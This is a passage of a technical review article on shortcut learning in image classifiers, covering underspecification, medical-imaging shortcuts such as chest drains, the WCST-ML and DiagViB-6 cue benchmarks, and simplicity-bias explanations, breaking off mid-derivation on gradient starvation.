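# Shortcut learning in underspecified vision tasks and its mitigation with diffusion models

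## Shortcuts and underspecified tasks

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on example images, each labelled with its correct class, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. A cue is any property of an image that can be used to predict its label, such as shape, colour, texture, background or position in the frame. Developers usually want the network to use one particular cue, called the intended cue, because it will still predict the label where they deploy the model. But the training procedure has no information about which cue is intended. It penalises wrong labels, so a network that predicts the right labels from another cue incurs no penalty.

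In an example from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), a training set contains photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the ground would both label every training image correctly, but they would label a cow in the desert differently. The ground is a shortcut, an easily learned cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes real networks that fail in this way, including some that misclassify cows on a beach and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

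Developers often miss such failures because they usually test on a random subset of the images they collected. These test images are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training images and show the same pairing of cows with grass. Out-of-distribution images come from a source that differs in some systematic way, such as another country, another camera or a deliberately altered scene. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests but fail on out-of-distribution ones. They trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify the training images. The network passed the in-distribution test but dropped to guessing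 when the shapes could appear in any corner. A convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut because it processes every part of an image in the same way, so the choice of architecture favours some cues over others.

### The near-optimal set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Lee and colleagues write this down as a set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the predictors that the network could become, $p$ the distribution of the training data, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the risk of a predictor $f$, meaning its average loss on images from $p$. The near-optimal set at level $\varepsilon$ is

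$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this set consists of the predictors that anyone would accept based on an ordinary test, including both the animal rule and the ground rule.

Held-out images from the same source cannot show which rule in the set relies on the intended cue. If the risk is the error rate, any two rules in the set each err on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images. At least one of them is wrong wherever their labels differ, so they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of all images. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a held-out set of 1,000 images contains on average no more than 20 on which the two disagree, and their true error rates lie within one percentage point of each other. A larger held-out set measures that small gap more precisely, but the gap does not indicate which rule relies on the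 intended cue. Images of cows on sand would help distinguish the rules, but the source supplies few or none.

Choosing between rules requires information from outside the source data, such as a label for one cow in the desert, a person who checks which region of the image drives the prediction, or an assumption built into the model. Identifiability results give the conditions under which data and assumptions together single out one rule. Diagnosis, unlike selection, requires only images whose cues point to different labels. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore prioritizes accuracy on such images, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML) turns the idea into a standard procedure.

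### Partial correlation, complete correlation and ignored evidence

How much the training data can do against a shortcut depends on how tightly it goes together with the intended cue.

Under complete correlation, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Both rules then have zero risk, so the ground rule stays in the near-optimal set however small $\varepsilon$ is.

If 5% of the animals stand on the other ground, the correlation is partial. A rule that uses only the ground errs on those 5%, and if the animal is always recognisable, any $\varepsilon$ below 5% excludes it. Usually, though, some animals are distant or blurred, and the predictor with the lowest risk then uses the animal when it is recognisable and the ground when it is not. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate, structural kind of failure, in which good in-distribution performance conflicts with the intended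 behaviour, so the best predictor for the training source is the wrong one for deployment. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, including information absent from the picture, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse.

A model can also learn to rely on a shortcut even when the training data contain evidence against it and the intended cue alone would be enough for a near-perfect score. A large network can memorise the few exceptions individually and use the shortcut for everything else. In this case the fault lies with the training procedure, and researchers usually attribute it to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on cues that are easy to learn.

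A method that works in one of these situations may be useless in another. Many methods against shortcuts give extra weight to training examples that break the correlation, but when the correlation is complete, there are no such examples. Lee and colleagues found that several methods that help on ordinary benchmarks fail when the underspecification is more severe.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

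D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in standard image models by varying only arbitrary training choices. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. They also fine-tuned a larger model, Big Transfer (BiT), which had been pretrained on about 300 million images. They fine-tuned it 30 times on ImageNet from the same checkpoint, varying the seed and the way of initialising the new weights. Each set of models is an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task.

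They then ran stress tests on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C consists of the ordinary test images with artificial damage such as pixelation or blur, here at the highest strength. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across the ensemble in brackets.

| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
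|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the damaged images. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

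On the standard test, the spread is sampling noise that arises because the test set is finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained small networks 60,000 times on another image collection, CIFAR-10. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so their advantage was specific to the images used to select them. Under a shift between training and test data, however, Jordan found large differences between runs that were not sampling noise, which agrees with D'Amour and colleagues.

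The experiment is indirect evidence for shortcuts. It shows that results on the standard test do not determine how a network behaves on other images, but a drop in accuracy on pixelated images does not reveal which cue the network was using. The differences between seeds are also small compared with the fall that all the copies share, from 76% to about 20%. Fifty networks with different seeds may well rely on the same cue. Lee and colleagues make this objection to ordinary ensembles, because every member has the same bias towards simple rules. Retraining the same network with different seeds is therefore a poor way to find the animal rule if the ground rule is easier.

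### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known medical example involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, a thin tube that shows up on the X-ray. Because the drain is inserted after diagnosis, patients who still need to be diagnosed do not have one.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a published type of classifier on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains, which were present in 80% of the collapsed lungs. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall,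 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model therefore did worse on untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their classifiers were more confident of pneumothorax when a chest drain was present, in healthy lungs as well as collapsed ones. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, which could also lower scores on drain-free images, but this difficulty alone would not raise the scores of healthy lungs with a drain.

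Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, set the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs themselves. In their training data, 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the others had none, so about a quarter of the images contradicted the shortcut. A standard network, DenseNet-121, reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed the pattern and 0.226 on images that broke it. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked images with only a drain above images with only a collapsed lung. Two recent medical foundation models (large pretrained networks, here kept frozen under a small trainable classifier) dropped less, from 0.88 to 0.58 and from 0.90 to 0.64.

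This looks like a shortcut learned against the evidence, but Kina and Petersen's explanation puts it closer to the structural conflict. Ordinary training fits the model to the disease rate in each group of patients. If the two classes are equally common, the odds of disease in their data are three to one with a drain and one to three without, so a well-calibrated model must change the odds ninefold when a drain is present. Only strong signs in the lung itself can outweigh that. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated the trained DenseNet so that both groups had the same assumed disease rate, its AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The network had encoded some signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them in its final layer. The test set held only 100 images, and the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

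### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

Large-scale, general-purpose pretraining does not seem to remove such problems for one family of cues, the traces left by how an image was taken and processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They could recover how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized from the encoders' output alone. Encoders trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive, and some of them identified these settings with over 80% accuracy. Even with 95% of each photograph masked, they identified the maker of the camera well above chance.

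Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Invisible Shortcuts* that an encoder would retain such traces because they correlate with content. For instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of building plots. In ImageNet, JPEG compression settings are only weakly associated with class (Cramér's V of 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the team strengthened the association artificially. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each class, then recompressed each training image with its class's setting with probability $p$, and with a random one otherwise. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of $p$.

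As $p$ rose, the networks encoded compression more strongly, and at high values their accuracy on the unaltered test images fell. Compression, the easier cue, displaced some of what they would otherwise have learned about the objects, even though the objects were still in every picture and a compression setting shared by some 45 classes cannot identify a class by itself. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the team had manipulated only compression. A second experiment used three subsets of 6.4 million captioned web images each, with weaker, natural and stronger links between camera data and topic. Stronger links again made the camera interfere more with recognition of content, though the test of how much camera data the encoders retained was less conclusive.

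To measure the interference, Stojnić and colleagues classify each test image by its nearest neighbours, once when images of its own class share its compression setting and once when images of other classes do. Accuracy differed by a modest 2.7 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. They propose two fixes. Blurring, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training cut the difference to 1.4 points. A linear layer added to the finished network, trained so that a second classifier can no longer identify the compression setting, cut it to 0.8 points. Together, the fixes cut it to 0.3 points, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. The altered training images also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. The linear layer reduced sensitivity to camera traces even though it was trained without labels for them, so its effect extends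 somewhat beyond the cue it was trained to remove. However, the researchers still had to know that low-level traces were the problem, and greyscale training would hurt performance wherever colour is the intended cue.

In the cow and camel example, the missing evidence is a picture of a cow on sand, which a diffusion model might generate. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. If it has a disentangled representation, an internal code in which separate parts correspond to separate cues, one can change the ground and keep the animal. Such a model could in principle produce a cow on sand even if every cow in its training data stood on grass. But generated images can also contain shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues trained classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and saved all the images with identical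 compression settings. The classifiers were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on real photographs, which suggests that the generator had reproduced traces of compression and resizing along with the objects.

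## How to test which cue a model uses

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML) provides test images whose cues disagree, and it works with any collection with labelled cues. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, named it after a clinical test in which people sort cards by one property, such as colour, and later have to switch to another. WCST-ML borrows only the idea of items that can be sorted correctly by several rules, and does not test switching.

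### One training set, several answer keys

The experimenter chooses $K$ cues and divides each into $L$ classes, so that no cue has an advantage from having more or fewer classes. If a cue has more than $L$ values, the experimenter drops the extra ones. A continuous cue such as age is split into $L$ intervals with equal numbers of images. Other properties vary at random.

The possible combinations form a grid of $L^K$ cells. Write a cell as $c = (c_1,\dots,c_K)$, where $c_k$ is the class of cue $k$, and let $X_c$ be an image from that cell. The training set, called the diagonal set, contains only the $L$ cells in which every cue has the same class number, and that number is the label:

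$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{diag}} = \{\, (X_c,\, c_1) : c_1 = c_2 = \dots = c_K \,\}.$$

Each pair is an image and its label, and every cell has the same number of images. The cues are therefore completely correlated.

Testing uses the whole grid. The experimenter labels the same images $K$ times, each time by a different cue, which gives one test set per cue:

$$\mathcal{D}_k = \{\, (X_c,\, c_k) : c \in \{1,\dots,L\}^K \,\}.$$

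The accuracy of a trained network $f$ on $\mathcal{D}_k$ is its unbiased accuracy for cue $k$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{c \in \{1,\dots,L\}^K} P\big(f(X_c) = c_k\big).$$

The paper prints a lower-case $k$ in the exponent, evidently a misprint, since the grid has $L^K$ cells whichever cue one is scoring.

An unbiased accuracy of 1 for a cue means that the network's output matches that cue in every cell. Scimeca and colleagues prove that such a network scores $1/L$ on every other cue. For example, a network that relies only on colour outputs 1 in every cell where colour has class 1. Shape takes each of its $L$ classes equally often in those cells, so it agrees with the output in one cell out of $L$. A network that guesses also scores $1/L$ on shape, but it scores $1/L$ on colour too, so one has to read the $K$ accuracies together.

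A second proposition links the test to the near-optimal set. Each cell in the training data rules out the networks that misclassify it, so the networks with zero loss on several cells are those with zero loss on each. The diagonal set covers few cells, so it rules out few networks. Networks that rely only on colour and networks that rely only on shape both fit it. No network belongs to both groups, because it would have to assign two classes to the same off-diagonal image.

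The paper's illustration uses colour, shape and scale, with three classes each. Small objects belong to class 1 by scale, triangles to class 2 by shape, and blue objects to class 3 by colour. The training set therefore contains no small triangles or blue triangles. If a network trained on it assigns a small blue triangle to class 1, its output agrees with scale, while class 2 would agree with shape and class 3 with colour.

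A single image is weak evidence, because a network that guesses also outputs one of the three classes. Most cells are also less informative than this one. Of the 27 cells in the example, only 6 separate all three cues. Two cues agree in 18 of the others, and all three agree in the 3 on the diagonal. The unbiased accuracy is the average over all 27 cells.

### Coloured shapes and faces

Scimeca and colleagues applied the procedure to two image collections, DSprites and UTKFace. DSprites contains computer-drawn shapes on a black background, in every combination of shape, scale, orientation and position. The team added four colours, which brought the total to 2,949,120 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and merged the labels of orientations that look identical, such as a square turned by 90 degrees. UTKFace contains face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning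 with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) later added CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and used two of the attributes, pale skin and oval face. The table gives that paper's set-up.

| Collection | Cues | Classes per cue | Cells in the grid | Cells on the diagonal | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
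| Coloured DSprites | colour, scale, shape, orientation | 3 | 81 | 3 | 34,998 |
| UTKFace | ethnicity, gender, age | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1,634 |
| CelebA | pale skin, oval face | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2,914 |

The cue with the fewest values limits the number of classes. In DSprites that cue is shape, with three values, and in UTKFace it is gender, recorded as male or female. The first paper gives the size of UTKFace as 33,488 images, and the second gives it as 23,708.

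DSprites is the cleaner test because it contains every combination of cues and its labels are exact. In photographs of people, other properties are correlated with the chosen cues. Beards, for example, are correlated with both gender and age. Selecting photographs from a fixed collection cannot make these other properties vary at random.

### Colour first, ethnicity first

The 2021 experiments compared three kinds of network. The first is a feed-forward network with five fully connected layers and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The second, ResNet20, is a small convolutional network. The third, a Vision Transformer (ViT), cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information across them. The team trained each network ten times on the diagonal sets, using different random starting weights each time.

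On DSprites, all three networks relied mainly on colour, with an unbiased accuracy near 100% for that cue. The feed-forward network and the ViT scored about 33.3% on each of the other cues, which is the $1/L$ expected from a model that uses only colour. ResNet20 relied less exclusively on colour, and its scores for the remaining cues fell in the order scale, shape, orientation. On UTKFace no cue dominated as strongly, but all three networks scored highest on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The feed-forward network's scores varied somewhat more between runs, though its ranking stayed the same.

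Scimeca and colleagues then made the dominant cue uninformative by varying it at random in the training images. Scale replaced colour as the dominant cue on DSprites, and gender replaced ethnicity on UTKFace. The remaining cues kept their order. Neutralising one shortcut may therefore only lead a network to use the next cue in the ranking, which may not be the intended one either.

The agreement between such different architectures is good evidence that the order doesn't depend only on one network's design. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to how complex a function each cue requires. The ten runs also gave much the same ranking, which supports the objection to ensembles whose members differ only in their seeds.

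Their further conclusion, that networks favour skin colour as a cue, goes beyond the UTKFace result, because the label there is ethnicity, which also correlates with other facial features. The CelebA experiment tests the conclusion more directly by using pale skin as a cue. All 100 of its ordinarily trained networks scored higher on pale skin than on oval face. But oval face was the only alternative cue, and it may be hard to recognise in a small photograph.

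### Cues that nobody labelled

WCST-ML can score only labeled cues, because it needs the labels to build each cue's test set. The cues need not be independent of each other or meaningful to people.

This limit shows up on UTKFace, where the networks classified held-out diagonal images almost perfectly, yet none of the three named cues accounted for that performance. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign of an additional, unlabelled shortcut. They may be right, but a network that combines only the named cues could produce the same result. For example, a network could output the class indicated by at least two of the three cues. It would classify every diagonal image correctly, but no single cue would explain its behaviour. It would agree with each cue in six of the eight cells, so its unbiased accuracy would be 75% for ethnicity, gender and age alike.

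A network that is right on the diagonal but whose outputs elsewhere are unrelated to the three cues would score 100% in two cells and 50% on average in the other six, or 62.5% for each cue. That is only 12.5 points below a network that takes a majority vote of the cues, and real networks could fall anywhere between the two. Looking at individual cells would separate them better. A majority-vote network gives the same output for nearly all images in a cell, while a network that relies on an unlabelled property would vary its output among images with the same age group, gender and ethnicity.

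The difficulty is greater on CelebA, where the task has two cues and two classes. In every off-diagonal image, each cue points to a different class, so any output agrees with exactly one of them. Even a network that relied on hairstyle would agree with either pale skin or oval face on every such image.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Researchers who test many networks often want to assign one cue to each network. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, a workshop paper by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest, and the later paper kept this criterion. The criterion assigns a cue even to a network that guesses. On UTKFace, such a network scores about 50% on ethnicity, gender and age, with small differences that depend on which images happen to be in the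 test set. In a group of networks that all guess, roughly a third would be assigned to each cue, so the group would look diverse even though none of the networks uses any of the cues.

Something similar probably affected the workshop results. One ensemble, trained on UTKFace with a loss term that rewards disagreement on generated images, averaged only 58.8% accuracy on diagonal images, where guessing gives 50%. The criterion still assigned 25% of its members to age, 54% to ethnicity and 21% to gender. The standard deviation of 26 points implies that some members did much better than average, and these may well have relied on a recognisable cue. These percentages do not separate those members from the ones that had failed to learn the task. In the later paper, the corresponding ensemble reached 83.7% on diagonal images and had no members assigned to age.

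The underlying mistake is to report only a comparison between cues. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises a better-known test, the cue-conflict benchmark, on the same grounds. The benchmark shows networks 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Its shape-bias score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it has not become any better at recognising shapes.

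WCST-ML does not have this defect if one reports all $K$ unbiased accuracies and the accuracy on the diagonal. A study that assigns a single cue to each network should at least require that the network can do the training task and that the highest score exceeds both $1/L$ and the second-highest score by more than sampling noise. Networks that don't meet these requirements should be listed separately as having no identifiable cue.

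### Equal correlation is not equal visibility

The diagonal set makes all cues equally predictive, but not equally easy to see. In DSprites, colour covers the entire object, whereas shape appears only along its outline. Hermann et al. (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish between a feature's availability, roughly how easily a network can extract it from the image, and how well it predicts the label. They found that some changes in availability made networks rely more on shortcuts. A WCST-ML ranking is therefore specific to the colours, sizes and shapes in the images used. Paler colours or larger differences in size might change the order.

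*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021), another controlled benchmark, includes a check of which cue a model uses. Its images show a single handwritten digit on a grey background, and the experimenter controls six cues: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. Each experiment uses three classes per cue and has one target cue. A second cue correlates with the target to a degree the experimenter sets, while the other four vary freely. The team ran each of the 30 ordered pairs of cues with five random selections of classes.

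When the second cue always goes together with the target, the training set is a diagonal set with two cues, but the scoring differs from WCST-ML. Eulig and colleagues test only on off-diagonal images and label them by the target. A network that relies on the other cue therefore scores 0%, while one that guesses scores 33%. In WCST-ML, both networks would score 33% on the target cue, and only their scores on the other cue would differ.

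The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained from scratch. "Mean" is the average over the five possible second cues, and "worst" is the lowest of the five accuracies. In the last column, 5% of the training images break the correlation.

| Target cue | No correlation | Complete correlation, mean | Complete correlation, worst | 5% exceptions, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
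| Position | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Hue | 100 | 74 | 0 | 100 |
| Lightness | 99 | 57 | 31 | 93 |
| Shape | 100 | 41 | 0 | 99 |
| Scale | 99 | 33 | 0 | 93 |
| Texture | 62 | 2 | 0 | 39 |

The first column shows how well ResNet-18 learns each cue when no other cue competes with it. The network learns shape and scale almost perfectly, so their low scores under complete correlation reflect competition between cues, not an inability to recognise them. But it reaches only 62% on texture even without a shortcut, which makes it much less surprising that the network favours every other cue over texture.

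The two benchmarks agree that colour usually beats shape, but they differ on other cues. Position was the strongest cue in DiagViB-6, but it varied at random in the WCST-ML experiments, so they could not have shown this. Shape did slightly better than scale on average in DiagViB-6, whereas scale ranked above shape for ResNet20 on DSprites. Pretraining also changed the ranking. A ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet weights averaged 85% on hue and 68% on position. Eulig and colleagues warn that their choice of classes is arbitrary, so their results do not establish which cues are stronger in general. The same caution should apply to WCST-ML, because the architectures that agreed were all trained from scratch on one rendering of each cue.

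When cues are tested in pairs, a dominant cue cannot hide how the others rank. In the WCST-ML test on DSprites, colour pushed the feed-forward network's scores for the other cues down to 33%, and the team had to remove colour before they could rank the rest. But WCST-ML needs fewer experiments and shows what happens when several cues compete at once, which is closer to the situation in a real photograph.

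DiagViB-6 also covers partial correlation, which a diagonal set excludes. When only 5% of the training images broke the correlation, with exceptions in every class, mean accuracy for shape rose from 41% to 99%. When Eulig and colleagues freed two of the three classes from the correlation but left the third tied to a single class of the other cue, accuracy on the third barely improved for any target except lightness.

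### Winning a conflict and relying on a cue

All of these tests put cues in conflict and record which one the model follows. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this does not show which cue the model relies on. A network may follow a cue in an artificial conflict because the cue is conspicuous, but depend on a different one in ordinary images. In a related case, Kina and Petersen's chest X-ray network had encoded signs of disease, but the drain outweighed them.

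Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They shuffle pieces of the image to destroy shape, smooth the surfaces to weaken texture, or remove the colour. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when large pieces were shuffled, but only 28% when the pieces were small enough to break up local shapes. People kept 76% with the small pieces. These results contradict the common belief, based on the cue-conflict benchmark, that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on texture.

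The same method could supplement WCST-ML. If a network trained on coloured DSprites stays accurate on greyscale diagonal images, it can use another cue even though it follows colour whenever the cues conflict. However, the method has to suppress each cue to a comparable degree, and the ImageNet experiment did not quite do so. By the team's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling small pieces left about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from the stronger suppression of shape.

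## Why training settles on the easy cue

The WCST-ML cues ranked in much the same order across network architectures and starting weights, although every cue is equally predictive in the diagonal set. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the reason in parameter space. A network with $D$ adjustable weights is a point in a $D$-dimensional space, and the training loss is the height at that point. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. Networks that rely on colour and networks that rely on orientation both fit the diagonal set, but if the colour networks occupy much more of the space, or training can reach them from farther away, a random start will usually lead to one of them.

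Ordinary training on the diagonal set rarely yields a network that relies on orientation. To get one, the team trained ResNet20 on the full grid of images, labelled by orientation. They did the same for the other cues, including colour, to keep the amount of training data equal.

### Flat regions, basins and paths

The team first plotted the diagonal loss around each solution along two random directions. On DSprites the surface was flat and wide around the colour solution and formed a narrow valley around the orientation solution. On UTKFace the ethnicity solution was only slightly flatter than the age solution. They also estimated the curvature at a solution $\theta$ by averaging the loss at random points a distance $\epsilon$ away:

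$$\hat\kappa(\theta,\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon r)\big] - \mathcal{L}(\theta)\Big),$$

where $r$ is a random direction of length 1. The loss rose fastest around the orientation solution on DSprites, as expected. On UTKFace it rose fastest around the gender solution, although networks prefer gender to age, so flatness matches the order of preference only in part. Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In many networks one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output, yet the loss surface around the new point has a different curvature.

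The second experiment, which is closer to training itself, estimated the size of each solution's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training arrives at that kind of solution. The team took a solution for one cue, shifted its weights by a random vector, retrained the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and measured its unbiased accuracy for each cue. Networks shifted far from the colour solution still returned to colour. Networks shifted from the shape, scale or orientation solution kept their cue after small shifts but moved towards colour as the shifts grew.

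This measure ranks the basins in the order colour, shape, scale, orientation. ResNet20's order of preference is the same except that scale comes before shape. The difference may not mean much, because distance is a poor guide to volume in so many dimensions. When $D$ is 1,000, a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 20,000 times the volume, and real basins are not balls. On UTKFace, the basins did follow the order of preference, but 50 epochs were too few for the shifted networks to settle on a clear cue.

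In the third experiment, the team joined a solution for a preferred cue, $\theta_p$, to one for a less preferred cue, $\theta_a$, by a curve

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_p + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m + t^2\,\theta_a, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and chose the middle point $\theta_m$ so that the diagonal loss stayed near zero all the way along. The two ends rely on different cues, so the network must switch somewhere. It generally switched once and quickly. Between colour and orientation, the switch came close to the orientation end, and between ethnicity and gender, the ethnicity stretch was the longer one. The diagonal set offers no resistance to such a switch, because the loss hardly changes. As a measure of how common each kind of solution is, though, a single curve samples very little of the space.

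### How complex is a cue?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the abundance of colour solutions by the simplicity of colour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a cue, they take the complexity of the simplest classifier $f$ that reproduces its labels with a loss below a small threshold $\delta$:

$$K(\text{cue}) = \min_{f:\ \mathcal{L}(f) < \delta} K(f).$$

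No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used the number of parameters instead. They varied the width of ResNet20 and recorded the smallest version that memorised the labels, with a training error below 1%.

| DSprites cue | Parameters needed | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
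| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

None of the networks tested could memorise orientation, so the parameter count given for it is a lower bound. Ranking the four cues by complexity gives exactly ResNet20's order. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence covers only four cues in one dataset, and the paper gives no such figures for faces. A more serious problem is that a small network may fail to memorise a labelling because training did not find the right weights, even though they exist. The parameter count would then partly measure how easily gradient training learns a cue, which is what it is supposed to explain.

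To link complexity to abundance, the paper uses a bound from earlier work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Here $p(f)$ is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function $f$, and the constants $a > 0$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If $a$ is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the upper bound on $p(f)$ by a factor of 1,024. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random networks.

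But the bound only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so some simple functions may be rare too. The limits for colour and shape also do not give the ratio of their actual probabilities. The bound does not describe gradient training, which follows the slope of the loss from its starting point and does not draw solutions at random. Applying the bound to training assumes that training reaches each kind of solution roughly in proportion to the space it occupies. The basin experiment gives some support to this assumption for one small network.

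### Half of the image goes unused

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. Their theorem concerns data with one coordinate that separates the classes with a single cut, one that needs two cuts because one class lies between two groups of the other, and many coordinates of pure noise. They prove that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer soon reaches a very low test error using almost only the one-cut coordinate. The weights on the two-cut coordinate barely move from their starting values, even though that coordinate also predicts the label perfectly.

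The team then built an image version. Each image joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from CIFAR-10. The two halves are completely correlated, so a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. After training four standard convolutional networks, the team replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from another image chosen at random. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were replaced, but their output scores hardly changed when the photographs were. The networks could have used the photographs, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the test with all ten classes of both collections and finds that the network still relied mainly on the digits.

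The digits are slightly better predictors than the photographs on new images, which could explain some of the preference. Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by making the simple feature less accurate than the complex ones. One coordinate is 95% accurate with a single cut, while each of the other 49 is 100% accurate but needs six cuts. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple coordinate and reached about 95% on test data, whereas networks trained without that coordinate reached 100%. The preference therefore lowered accuracy even on the ordinary test. On the training data, the networks that used the simple coordinate scored between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples that it misclassifies.

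### Gradient starvation

One possible mechanism is that learning the easy cue removes the signal the network would use to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea and formally defined it.

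The mechanism follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a network output $\hat y$, the loss on one image and the size of its slope are

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-y\hat y}\big), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y\hat y}}.$$

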